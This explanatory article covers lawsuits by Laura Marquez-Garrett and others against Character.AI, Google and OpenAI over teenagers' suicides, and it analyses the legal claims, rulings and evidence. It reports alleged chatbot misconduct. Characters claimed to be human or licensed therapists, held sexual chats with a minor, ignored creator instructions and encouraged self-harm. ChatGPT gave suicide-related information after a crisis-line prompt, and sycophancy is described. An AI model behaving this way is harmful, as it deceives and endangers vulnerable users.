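# Laura Marquez-Garrett's lawsuits against OpenAI and other chatbot makers over suicides

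## The Wired profile and the lawyer it describes

Laura Marquez-Garrett is an American lawyer who sues technology companies on behalf of families. She first sued social media companies and now also sues makers of AI chatbots, above all OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The families in the chatbot cases say that a chatbot contributed to a relative's death, usually by suicide. OpenAI contests the claims against it. Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from the complaints that open the lawsuits and the chat logs quoted in them. Complaints contain only one side's allegations, which no court has yet tested in these cases.

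Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The International Association for Suicide Prevention helps people elsewhere find support.

### The profile and its sources

Wired, an American technology magazine, published its profile of Marquez-Garrett, "The Fight to Hold AI Companies Accountable for Children's Deaths", on 19 March 2026. The profile centres on Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia who died by suicide and whose last known conversation was with ChatGPT. Marquez-Garrett represents his father, Cedric Lacey.

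OpenAI responded to Wired only by pointing to a blog post. By then, the company had published at least two posts on lawsuits of this kind. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that another family's complaint had quoted "selective portions" of a teenager's chats. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked the public to reserve judgement because such cases involve circumstances "often not reflected in the initial filings". That is a fair description of a complaint, but it applies equally to a defendant's filings. Neither post addresses the allegations in the Lacey complaint.

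The profile describes the plaintiffs' cases at length and tests few of their claims. Some of this imbalance comes from what each side makes public. A family can quote a chat log in a public complaint on the first day, whereas OpenAI, citing privacy, filed the transcripts in one family's case under seal. The profile is a good guide to what the plaintiffs' lawyers believe and want, but a much weaker one to what happened in any single case.

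A grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported the article. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC News about a reporter whom Tarbell paid. OpenAI objected that Tarbell gets part of its funding from the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks and that figured in the reporter's story. Coefficient Giving, a foundation with ties to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, also funds Tarbell. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and people at three news organisations told Tani that Tarbell's fellows work under the newsroom's own editors.

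That quarrel was about fellowships, which place a journalist in a newsroom for several months, not about modest reporting grants. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) gave a range of $1,000 to $20,000 for a later round of grants and listed accountability reporting on leading AI companies among the subjects Tarbell wanted. The funding may help explain why an article like the Wired profile exists, but no evidence has emerged that it changed what Wired printed.

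### Marquez-Garrett, Bergman and Jain

Marquez-Garrett (Wired mostly uses "they") graduated from Harvard Law School in 2002 and spent about twenty years in corporate litigation, mostly for defendants. At the firm Lane Powell, they founded and led the electronic discovery group, which found, preserved and analysed digital records for use in court. That experience is especially relevant to the chatbot cases, where the main evidence is chat logs.

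In early 2022 Marquez-Garrett moved to the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), which sues the kind of company they used to defend. According to their speaker biography for MTMP, a conference for lawyers who bring mass injury claims, they moved because they wanted to hold social media companies accountable when those companies "fail to protect users from foreseeable harm". Marquez-Garrett has since filed more than 1,200 complaints against technology companies, by SMVLC's count.

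Marquez-Garrett also sits on the board of the children's advocacy group Fairplay and has argued in print for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Congress. Wired describes the rays they have had tattooed for children who died. Their legal position is that AI is a product like any other, and that a company that sells a dangerous one should pay for the harm. *Laura Marquez-Garrett Featured in WIRED* (2026), a notice of the profile from their firm, Social Media Victims Law Center, contrasts such a product with a "neutral platform", which is how social media companies have usually presented themselves.

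The firm got the idea from asbestos litigation. Matthew Bergman, who founded SMVLC in 2021, had spent thirty years representing people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. According to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Matthew Bergman Recognized in The Trial Lawyer Magazine* (2026), he saw the same pattern in social media: a popular product, a documented link to serious harm, and a company that knew of the risk and kept quiet.

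The obstacle was Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. To get around it, Bergman sued over the design of the services, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, rather than what users had posted. The approach has had some success, including a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026. Bergman and Marquez-Garrett have been involved in more than 1,500 of the more than 3,000 such lawsuits of the past five years. Other figures for the firm's size vary widely. Lewis & Clark Law School, where Bergman chairs the board of visitors, lists more than 2,500 clients, while the Aspen Ideas Festival's *Laura Marquez-Garrett* gives a figure of more than 4,000 families. These figures come from biographies of speakers and board members, and nobody seems to have audited them.

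In the autumn of 2025 the two lawyers filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Lacey case. They announced the suits jointly with Tech Justice Law, a much smaller nonprofit that works with SMVLC on many of the chatbot cases. Meetali Jain, a human rights lawyer who had represented detainees at Guantanamo Bay, founded the nonprofit in 2023 as the Tech Justice Law Project. In May 2024 she received a call from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died after long conversations with a character on Character.AI. Jain then took on Garcia's case, the first wrongful death case against a chatbot maker.

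In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), Jain estimated that about 250 people had since contacted her organisation about harm they blame on chatbots. Roughly 80% of them were men. Some described suicides and self-harm, others delusions or a dependence that took up as much as 16 hours a day. The lawyers therefore have far more potential clients than filed cases, but the figure can't be used to estimate how common such harm is among users, because it counts only people who went looking for a lawyer.

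### How such a lawsuit runs

These are civil cases, so nobody faces prison. The family asks for money, and often for a court order that would make the company change its product. The family's lawyers start a case by filing a complaint, which names the defendants, gives the family's account of what happened and lists the legal claims. SMVLC's complaints can run to 160 pages, with footnotes, internal company documents and accounts from relatives. A complaint is still one side's account, even though that much detail can make it read like the findings of an inquiry.

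A California court has joined several of the ChatGPT cases into one proceeding, where OpenAI can respond with a demurrer, an argument that a claim fails in law even if every alleged fact is true. For example, if a man sued his neighbour for painting a fence an ugly colour, the neighbour would not need to defend the colour, because no law forbids ugly fences. Other American courts call much the same procedure a "motion to dismiss".

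A judge who rejects a demurrer lets the claim proceed without deciding whether its allegations are true. Social Media Victims Law Center's *TIME Magazine Features Matthew P. Bergman and SMVLC* (2025) reports that judges have allowed more than 1,500 social media cases to proceed despite Section 230, but the families in those cases still had to prove their claims.

Discovery, the exchange of evidence, comes next. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A family's lawyers will want the company's safety tests and its staff's messages from before a release, and the company will want the dead person's medical records and other evidence of their state of mind. Relatives can find this very hard, and OpenAI has promised to seek only information relevant to the case.

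If the case goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether the family's account is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. Most civil cases end before trial. The sides can settle at any point, normally for an undisclosed sum, and a settlement doesn't establish whether the allegations are true.

### What the families have to prove

One complaint usually makes several claims, since each requires different proof. Two of them differ in whose loss they cover. A *wrongful death* claim belongs to the surviving relatives and covers their own loss from a death the defendant allegedly caused. For example, if a lorry driver runs a red light and kills a man, his widow can sue for the income and companionship she has lost. A *survival* claim is one the dead person could have brought, which their estate or heirs carry on. If the man lived for a week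 in hospital before he died, his estate can sue for that week's medical bills.

The other claims concern what the defendant did wrong. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care, such as when a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a sign and a customer slips. Under *strict product liability*, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it does, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If the handle comes off a new kettle and the water scalds the buyer, the maker is liable even if it inspected its kettles carefully.

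A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's design, so every copy has it. For example, if a chair is designed with its legs too close together, every chair of that model will tip over. *Failure to warn* means that the maker did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about, for example when a biscuit contains peanuts and the packet doesn't mention them.

Marquez-Garrett insists on the word "product" because strict liability applies to products. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, a family can base its case on the chatbot's design and has less need to prove that particular people at OpenAI were careless. Otherwise, the family must rely on negligence and other claims.

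Either way, the family must also prove causation, meaning that the defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in the death. The comparison with asbestos is weakest here, because suicide usually has several causes and no medical test can show that a chatbot was one of them. Mesothelioma seldom has a known cause other than asbestos, so the diagnosis itself is strong evidence that asbestos caused it.

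### How a chatbot writes a reply

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. When a user sends a message, the model calculates a probability for each possible next piece, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Nobody at OpenAI writes the reply or reads it before the user does.

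The prediction depends on everything the model is given, including the earlier part of the conversation and some instructions from the company that the user doesn't see. ChatGPT's Memory feature can also add details from conversations weeks earlier. The same sentence may therefore get quite different answers when two people type it, or when one person types it on two different nights.

Most of these cases involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, partly on people's judgements of which replies are better. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so this training can unintentionally produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

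Bergman made the plaintiffs' stronger allegation in a joint press release with Tech Justice Law, saying that OpenAI "designed GPT-4o to emotionally entangle users" and released it without the safeguards they needed. Whether OpenAI intended to entangle users would matter a great deal to a jury's view of the company, but less to a design defect claim, which depends on the product.

Safeguards are the training, filters and product rules meant to stop harmful replies and direct users to help. Training can teach a model to decline certain requests and offer a crisis line. A filter is a separate program that scans messages for signs of danger. Product rules include the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025, which can notify parents about a teenager's use of ChatGPT.

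Training and filters make bad replies less likely but don't rule them out, so OpenAI reports their performance as the share of replies that fall short of its own standard. Fortune (2025) reported that most experts think developers are unlikely ever to fully eliminate unwanted behaviour, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can weaken over long conversations. In February 2026 OpenAI said more than 900 million people used ChatGPT weekly, so even if the safeguards failed only one user in a million each week, that would be about 900 people.

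## The Garcia case against Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Orlando, Florida, sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her son Sewell, who had died by suicide that February. The suit was the first of its kind and did not involve OpenAI. SMVLC and the Tech Justice Law Project represented her. The case settled ten months before its trial date, after a federal judge had ruled on whether a family could bring such a claim.

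### How Character.AI works

Character.AI is an app in which users exchange messages with AI "characters". The character a user picks may imitate a celebrity, a figure from fiction or a stock type such as a teacher or therapist. Like ChatGPT, the characters run on a large language model. They differ from one another because the model also receives a short description of the character it is supposed to play.

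Any user can write that text. According to Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), the creator fills in a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, an opening greeting and a "definition", which usually contains sample dialogue. Users can also describe themselves in what the app calls a persona. Sewell had several, with names like Aegon and Jaeden Targaryen, from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*.

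Section 230 might have protected Character.AI if other users had written the characters' lines. The complaint therefore stresses that a creator writes only the greeting, while the company's model generates everything after it. Garcia's lawyers also tested how far the model follows a creator's instructions, using an account that gave the user's age as 13. They told one character never to kiss anyone, but it did after a few exchanges. They told another never to tell stories, but it told one on the first request. The tests lasted about two hours, so they show that characters can break their instructions but not how often they do.

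The app looks like an ordinary messaging service. Three dots appear while the model prepares a reply, and the replies contain hesitations such as "Uhm". According to the complaint, many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. Small type at the bottom of the screen reminded users that everything characters say is made up. The app was free, with a premium version at $9.99 a month, and until the summer of 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and over.

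### What Garcia found in her son's accounts

Sewell started using the app in April 2023, just after his 14th birthday. Over the following months he withdrew from his family, quit the school basketball team and got into trouble in class. His parents sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and recommended less social media. Neither the therapist nor his parents knew about Character.AI. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with a character called Daenerys shortly before he died.

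A detective told Garcia that Character.AI had been open on the phone. She had never heard of the app. According to *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), Sewell's iCloud account was linked to hers, so she could reset his password and get into his Character.AI profile. She recovered some of his conversations there and found a journal in his bedroom. She spent about two months on this before sending everything to a lawyer.

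According to the complaint, many of the conversations were sexual, although Sewell had mentioned his age in some of them. The Daenerys character professed love for him and asked him to be faithful. In his journal, he wrote about her as a real person and about leaving this reality for hers.

The chat logs are more mixed on suicide than the complaint suggests. Garcia's lawyers quote a conversation in which the character kept returning to the subject, asked Sewell whether he had a plan, and told him his doubts were no reason to hold back. In other conversations, Barron found replies that discouraged suicide. In September 2023, a therapist character pleaded with Sewell not to harm himself and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a hotline. Daenerys also usually objected when he wrote plainly about killing himself, but she urged him to come when he wrote about "coming home" to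 her.

Their last exchange was of this second kind. The complaint treats it as encouragement to die. But a program that continues a love story with a likely next line could also be expected to write it, since "come home" is harmless in most love stories. That explanation doesn't necessarily help the company, because a product that can't tell the two meanings apart may be dangerous for a lonely 14-year-old.

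The complaint also acknowledges a gap in the record. Users can edit a character's replies, and the app then puts the word "edited" underneath. Some of Sewell's conversations carry that label, and his mother's lawyers could not tell what the original replies had been, though they expected the company to have them.

### From the logs to a design claim

Barron recalls that parents had earlier sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and the makers of *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Mortal Kombat* over words and images, and lost each time. Garcia's lawyers therefore used the conversations mainly as evidence of how the company had built the app.

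The complaint alleges that certain design changes would have reduced the danger at little or no cost. Characters would not call themselves "I", say "um", tell personal anecdotes or speak in human-sounding voices. The chat window would not imitate a messaging app. Disclaimers would be prominent, sexual material would be for adults only, and the company would warn users of the dangers.

These proposals are not equally convincing. Some would amount to abolishing the product, such as stopping characters from saying "I", because a fictional character can hardly work without it. The company could keep the product while keeping sexual material from children, and in the autumn of 2025 it went further, announcing that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18.

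The other claims draw on the same features. The lawyers based the failure to warn claim partly on the age rating, and the negligence per se claim on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. They also sued under Florida's consumer protection law because characters had presented themselves as humans and licensed therapists. Their unjust enrichment claim was that the defendants had unfairly kept Sewell's subscription fees and personal data.

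### Why Garcia also sued Google and the founders

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had earlier built chatbots at Google, which declined to release their work, citing its safety and fairness policies. Former employees told Barron that suicide was an especially difficult subject in the safety review. The engineers could get the chatbot to respond properly to explicit statements about suicide, but people in distress often speak indirectly. Romal Thoppilan, the project's head of safety, wrote a memo on such situations and later followed the founders to Character.AI. If a jury believed this account, it would be strong evidence that people at the company could have foreseen replies like the ones Sewell received.

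The founders left Google in November 2021 and launched their app less than a year later. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's model and hire back Shazeer, De Freitas and several colleagues. Shazeer made about $750 million from the deal.

In the complaint, Garcia's lawyers alleged that the founders had left Google to develop a product it considered too risky to release under its own name, and that Google had contributed money, staff and technology. They alleged much of this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they suspect but can't yet prove. They also predicted that the deal would leave Character.AI an empty shell after about 18 months of financing. If so, a judgment against the company alone might have been worth very little.

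Google denied responsibility, telling the court that it had not made or distributed the app, that the app contained none of its proprietary components, and that it was only an investor and service provider. It also denied knowing of any wrongdoing by Character.AI.

### Judge Conway's order

All the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida heard their arguments in April 2025 and ruled in May. In her 49-page *Order* (2025), she took the facts in Garcia's amended complaint as true, as judges do on a motion to dismiss.

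Conway first considered whether the founders, who live in California, could be sued in Florida. They argued that the court had no power over them. Garcia's lawyers replied that the company was the founders' alter ego, so its ties to Florida counted as theirs. Conway gave Garcia's lawyers time to gather evidence on this and let the founders raise the objection again after 90 days, which they did.

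Conway kept Google in the case on two grounds. The first was Garcia's allegation that Google had supplied a component of the product by contributing intellectual property and the computing power the app needed to exist. Conway said it would not be enough if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had already published. The second was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. For that, Conway relied on allegations that Google's researchers had identified dangers in the earlier model.

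The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the characters say. Conway agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining what made it similar. Courts protect video games because they communicate ideas, and Conway doubted that words strung together by a language model did so too. She left the question open, so the company could have tried again with better arguments.

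Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". Courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products, but a Florida court had treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as one when the alleged defect lay in the app itself. Conway counted the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms among the alleged defects in Character.AI. Her distinction may be hard to apply at a trial, since conversation allegedly harmed Sewell. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

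She then took the remaining claims in turn:

| Claim | Defendants' main objection | Conway's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | They had no duty to prevent a user's suicide | Survives: they allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Negligence per se | The chats did not simulate sexual activity as the Florida statute requires | Survives: neither side had argued the point in any depth |
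| Failure to warn | Nothing shows that Garcia would have heeded a warning | Survives: she says she would have kept Sewell off the app |
| Deceptive trade practices | Nothing shows that a deception harmed Sewell | Survives: he allegedly believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell got premium features for his money | Survives: his data may have been worth more than he received |
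| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous or aimed at Garcia | Dismissed |

Section 230 does not appear in the order at all. The wrongful death claim went ahead with the others.

The ruling was a victory for families, but other courts don't have to follow it because Conway is a trial judge. Her reasoning may persuade other judges, but only a higher court could have made it binding on them, even in her own district. Defendants in federal court also have no automatic right to appeal at this stage of a case. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), urged Conway to let an appeals court consider the First Amendment question immediately, because early rulings on a new technology tend to shape later ones. The case ended without an appellate ruling on that question.

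Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) called the decision "truly historic" and described the core issue as whether the language model was a defective product. That goes further than Conway's holding on product status, which concerned the app and its features. The law professor Eric Goldman was more sceptical, and wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope".

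### The settlements

The trial was due to start in November 2026. On 7 January 2026, court filings revealed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, but does not name the other families.

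The settlement terms are confidential. Court filings described a "mediated settlement in principle", which the parties still had to finalise (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). Conway dismissed Garcia's case later that month. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing (Levine, *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, 2026).

About a week after the agreement became public, SMVLC and Character.AI issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. The praise is striking because SMVLC had accused Character.AI of knowingly exploiting children. The statement followed a confidential deal, so it is poor evidence that those steps work.

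No jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or whether Google shared the blame. Conway never revisited the speech question with a full set of evidence.

### Other cases against Character.AI

SMVLC had filed three more suits against the company in September 2025. In the best known, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, allege that she died by suicide after extensive conversations with a character on the app. The other two involve children in New York and Colorado who survived.

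States have also sued, starting with Kentucky in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation and accuses the company of marketing the app as safe while exposing children to sexual content and self-harm material. An unredacted version of the complaint, made public in October 2026, describes conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce such replies, but the company had since added safety measures. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over characters that posed as licensed professionals, including a supposed psychiatrist that allegedly gave a user a fake licence number.

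These state cases are easier to prove than Garcia's in one respect, because they don't depend on showing that the app caused a particular death. Kentucky can rely on what the company told the public and how it handled children's data, and Pennsylvania can rely on its rules about who may practise medicine. However, the state cases do not compensate a family for its loss.

### The Senate hearing and Hawley's bill

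On 16 September 2025, while her case was pending, Garcia testified at "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots", a hearing held by a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri.

In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told the senators that she had not been allowed to read messages Sewell wrote in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers had obtained them in the lawsuit, but the company claimed they were confidential "trade secrets". The conversations she had recovered through his account did not include these messages.

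She also said that the chatbot had never told Sewell that it was not human or that he needed to talk to a human who could help. Barron reported a month later that the therapist character had given advice about family and a hotline, which partly counters her claim. The advice does not address her complaint that the platform had no way of alerting an adult.

Garcia asked Congress to preserve state product liability law, which would protect lawsuits like hers. She also asked it to ban romantic or sensual chatbot replies to children, require age checks, safety testing and crisis procedures, give parents access to their children's data, and prevent companies from using the First Amendment as a defence for exploiting children. Most of these additional measures would set rules that apply before anyone is harmed.

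Hawley's bill on AI companions for minors is called the GUARD Act. Congress had still not filled the gap by the following summer. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described federal action in June as uncertain, with states stepping in. That month, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a bill to create a federal framework for children's safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

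Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans failed for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose, who writes for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls would have helped Garcia only if she had known what to look for. She had her son's passcode and checked his phone, but she didn't know that Character.AI existed.

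State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. The following month, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google was helping to draft such laws while pushing to exempt some of the industry's key products.

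## The Lacey case against OpenAI

Character.AI offers conversation with invented characters, so it was fairly easy for Garcia's lawyers to argue that her son had formed a relationship with one. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and Amaurie Lacey first used it for everyday questions and schoolwork. His father's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT made Amaurie emotionally dependent on it and, with much stronger evidence, that it gave him information about suicide hours before he died.

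### Amaurie and his family

Amaurie lived in Calhoun, a small city in north-west Georgia. In the press release announcing the lawsuit, Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) wrote that he came to confide in ChatGPT about his deepening depression and suicidal thoughts. In one reply, ChatGPT told him that he wasn't "broken or hopeless" and described itself as "someone in your corner". His family had believed that ChatGPT was helping him.

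He died on 2 June 2025, aged 17. His sister found his last conversation with ChatGPT on his phone. Their father, Cedric Lacey, took the case to Marquez-Garrett, whose firm was already suing Character.AI on Garcia's behalf.

Marquez-Garrett and their colleagues filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 6 November 2025 (case number CGC-25-630808). Cedric Lacey is suing for himself and as the "successor-in-interest" of his son, Amaurie, meaning the person who can carry on Amaurie's own legal claims. The defendants are three OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, the chief executive.

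OpenAI would have difficulty contesting a California court's jurisdiction because its headquarters are in San Francisco, whereas Character.AI's founders could argue that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. But OpenAI could argue that Georgia law should govern some of the claims, because Amaurie lived and died in Georgia.

### The "Joking and Support" log

According to the press release, Amaurie started four conversations with ChatGPT on 1 June. The last began at 4:18 p.m. and was about suicide. ChatGPT, which automatically gives each conversation a short title, titled this one "Joking and Support".

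Wired reported that ChatGPT first urged Amaurie to talk to someone and gave him the 988 crisis line number. When he later asked for information connected with suicide, ChatGPT hesitated, then answered. It also answered another question in detail and offered more help. Amaurie's next message made the connection with suicide clear, but according to his father's lawyers, nobody at OpenAI intervened.

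Social Media Victims Law Center left the crisis line out of its press release, a serious omission because anyone who read only the release would think ChatGPT had never directed Amaurie to help. OpenAI's complaint about "selective portions" in another family's case has some merit here too.

But the full sequence doesn't clearly favour OpenAI. ChatGPT's offer of a crisis line shows that something in the conversation had already set off a safeguard, which makes the later answers harder to excuse than if Amaurie had given no sign of danger. His lawyers can argue that an early warning sign should affect every reply that follows. OpenAI can reply that its safeguards did respond and that a model can't always tell what a user means.

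The title is weaker evidence than it may look. ChatGPT usually writes a title from the first messages in a conversation. "Joking" may mean that Amaurie opened with a joke, or that the model mistook something serious for one. A lawyer for the family could present the title as proof that ChatGPT misread him, and a lawyer for OpenAI could present it as proof that his messages were ambiguous. Under either reading, the title is little evidence of how ChatGPT answered later.

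The lawyers also allege that the conversation triggered no alert and that no human learned of it. The family knows only that nobody contacted them. A chat log can't establish either claim, because it wouldn't normally include a filter's score for a message or a note that an employee had looked at it.

### How Memory works

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so ChatGPT's Memory feature stores information about the user and adds some of it to the text that the model receives in new conversations.

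ChatGPT remembers details about users in two ways. It keeps a list of saved facts, such as "is vegetarian" or "has a daughter called Ruth". Users can ask it to remember something, or it can save a fact without being asked. ChatGPT also draws on earlier conversations for details that may be useful, even if they were never on the list.

Suppose a student mentions in March that she is nervous about a chemistry exam. In April she opens a new conversation and asks for a revision timetable. Before passing her request to the model, the software adds a line saying she is nervous about a chemistry exam. The timetable then starts with chemistry and includes some encouragement. It may seem to the student that ChatGPT has been thinking about her, but the model has only received one extra line of text.

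ChatGPT's memory is on by default. Users can switch it off, delete saved facts or open a temporary chat that doesn't use it. Deleting a conversation does not delete a fact that ChatGPT saved from it, so that fact can still shape replies after a user clears the chat history.

In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a broader ability to refer to past chats for paying users. It began extending a lighter version to free users only on 3 June, the day after Amaurie died. If he had a free account, ChatGPT could probably carry over only saved facts from one conversation to the next. His lawyers don't say in their public summaries which kind of account he had.

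### From Memory to dependence

In their argument about dependence, Lacey's lawyers object to a warm, flattering chatbot also having Memory, so that it knows what a lonely teenager told it last week. *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, distinguishes these two features. Personality is the human-like traits a chatbot displays, such as friendliness or humour, and personalization is how it adapts to a particular user, for example through memory. The lawyers' argument needs both, because a bank's website can remember a customer's details for years without anyone growing attached to it.

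*Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a case summary by co-counsel Tech Justice Law, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep track of past conversations, mirror the user's emotions, ask follow-up questions and respond with affection. Amaurie allegedly formed an intense relationship with it and withdrew from other activities and people. According to the summary, after "weeks" of growing dependence, ChatGPT gave him the information he used to end his life.

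Each step is plausible, but the order of events is uncertain. People with depression often withdraw from friends and activities, and someone who has withdrawn may talk to a chatbot more. ChatGPT could have caused Amaurie's isolation, deepened it or had no effect on it. The lawyers' descriptions suggest different orders. The complaint, as quoted in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025), alleges that ChatGPT "caused addiction, depression", but in the press release Amaurie confides in ChatGPT about a depression he already seems to have.

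Memory could also have made ChatGPT safer. If it had saved that a 17-year-old user had talked about suicide, ChatGPT could have been more cautious with his later questions. The family's case would be strong if OpenAI's records showed that ChatGPT had this information on 1 June and answered anyway. If the records showed that Memory was off or had saved only his homework topics, the family's lawyers would lose much of their explanation for how the dependence developed.

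### The claims

A week after filing the case, Lacey's lawyers summarised his claims in a memorandum asking for one judge to hear similar cases. The memorandum appears with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). It needs some care as a source, because the lawyers list a wrongful death claim for two plaintiffs who are alive and give another user's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. They also write that Amaurie died from harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", a phrase they repeat for everyone who died, but their public account of Amaurie doesn't describe a delusion.

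**Design defect.** Under strict product liability, the lawyers argue that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous as designed. They name five features that allegedly fostered dependence:

- a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details"
- human-like mannerisms that suggested empathy
- sycophancy
- a tendency to keep conversations going
- availability at any hour

They add that OpenAI could detect dangerous conversations, interrupt them, direct users to help and flag messages for human review, but "chose not to activate these safeguards".

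That last allegation is too broad for this case, because ChatGPT did direct Amaurie to help. The log better supports a narrower claim, that the safeguard worked once and then failed to stop the answers that followed. With that claim, the family could also propose a clearer design, in which ChatGPT ends the conversation or refuses certain information for the rest of it. That change would leave ChatGPT useful for schoolwork, while removing its memory, warmth and round-the-clock availability would make it a very different product.

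In the **failure-to-warn** claim, the lawyers allege that OpenAI knew of the dangers and told neither users nor the parents of minors. Cedric Lacey may be in a better position here than Garcia, who had never heard of Character.AI. The Lacey family knew about ChatGPT and thought well of it, which makes it easier to believe that a clear warning would have changed what they did. However, small type on Amaurie's screen probably wouldn't have reached them.

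The same lawyers made a related argument in the complaint they filed that day over the death of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the complaint argues that ChatGPT's human-like design hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support. On that argument, OpenAI would have had to warn users that they might come to rely on ChatGPT emotionally, as well as that its answers might be wrong.

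The negligence claims cover much the same design and the same missing warnings, but they depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The main added allegation is that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o. The complaint calls Amaurie's death the "foreseeable consequence" of a decision by OpenAI and Altman to cut safety testing short. To prove this, the lawyers will have to show that testing was cut short and also connect the tests OpenAI allegedly skipped to the failure in Amaurie's conversation. For example, they could show that a longer test would have found that GPT-4o could offer a crisis line and later give dangerous information.

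The **negligence per se** claim relies on section 401(a) of the California Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage someone to commit suicide. The lawyers argue that OpenAI broke this law, so the court should presume that it was negligent. The claim doesn't appear in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed ten weeks earlier.

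The claim relies on ChatGPT's answers in the log, and the difficulty is proving that OpenAI acted "deliberately". If a friend had read Amaurie's messages and given him the same answers, a prosecutor would ask what the friend knew and meant to do. But no employee read the messages before ChatGPT replied, and courts don't treat a language model as a person with intentions. The lawyers could argue that OpenAI acted deliberately when it designed and released the system, but deciding to release a risky product isn't obviously the same as deliberately helping a particular person die. This looks like the hardest of Lacey's claims to prove, and the most vulnerable to an argument that Georgia law should apply.

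California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to McGuireWoods, the lawyers in the Shamblin case argue that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence, because it uses clinical empathy and open-ended questions to change how people feel. ChatGPT's reply offering Amaurie "someone in your corner" could support a similar argument, although friends say such things too.

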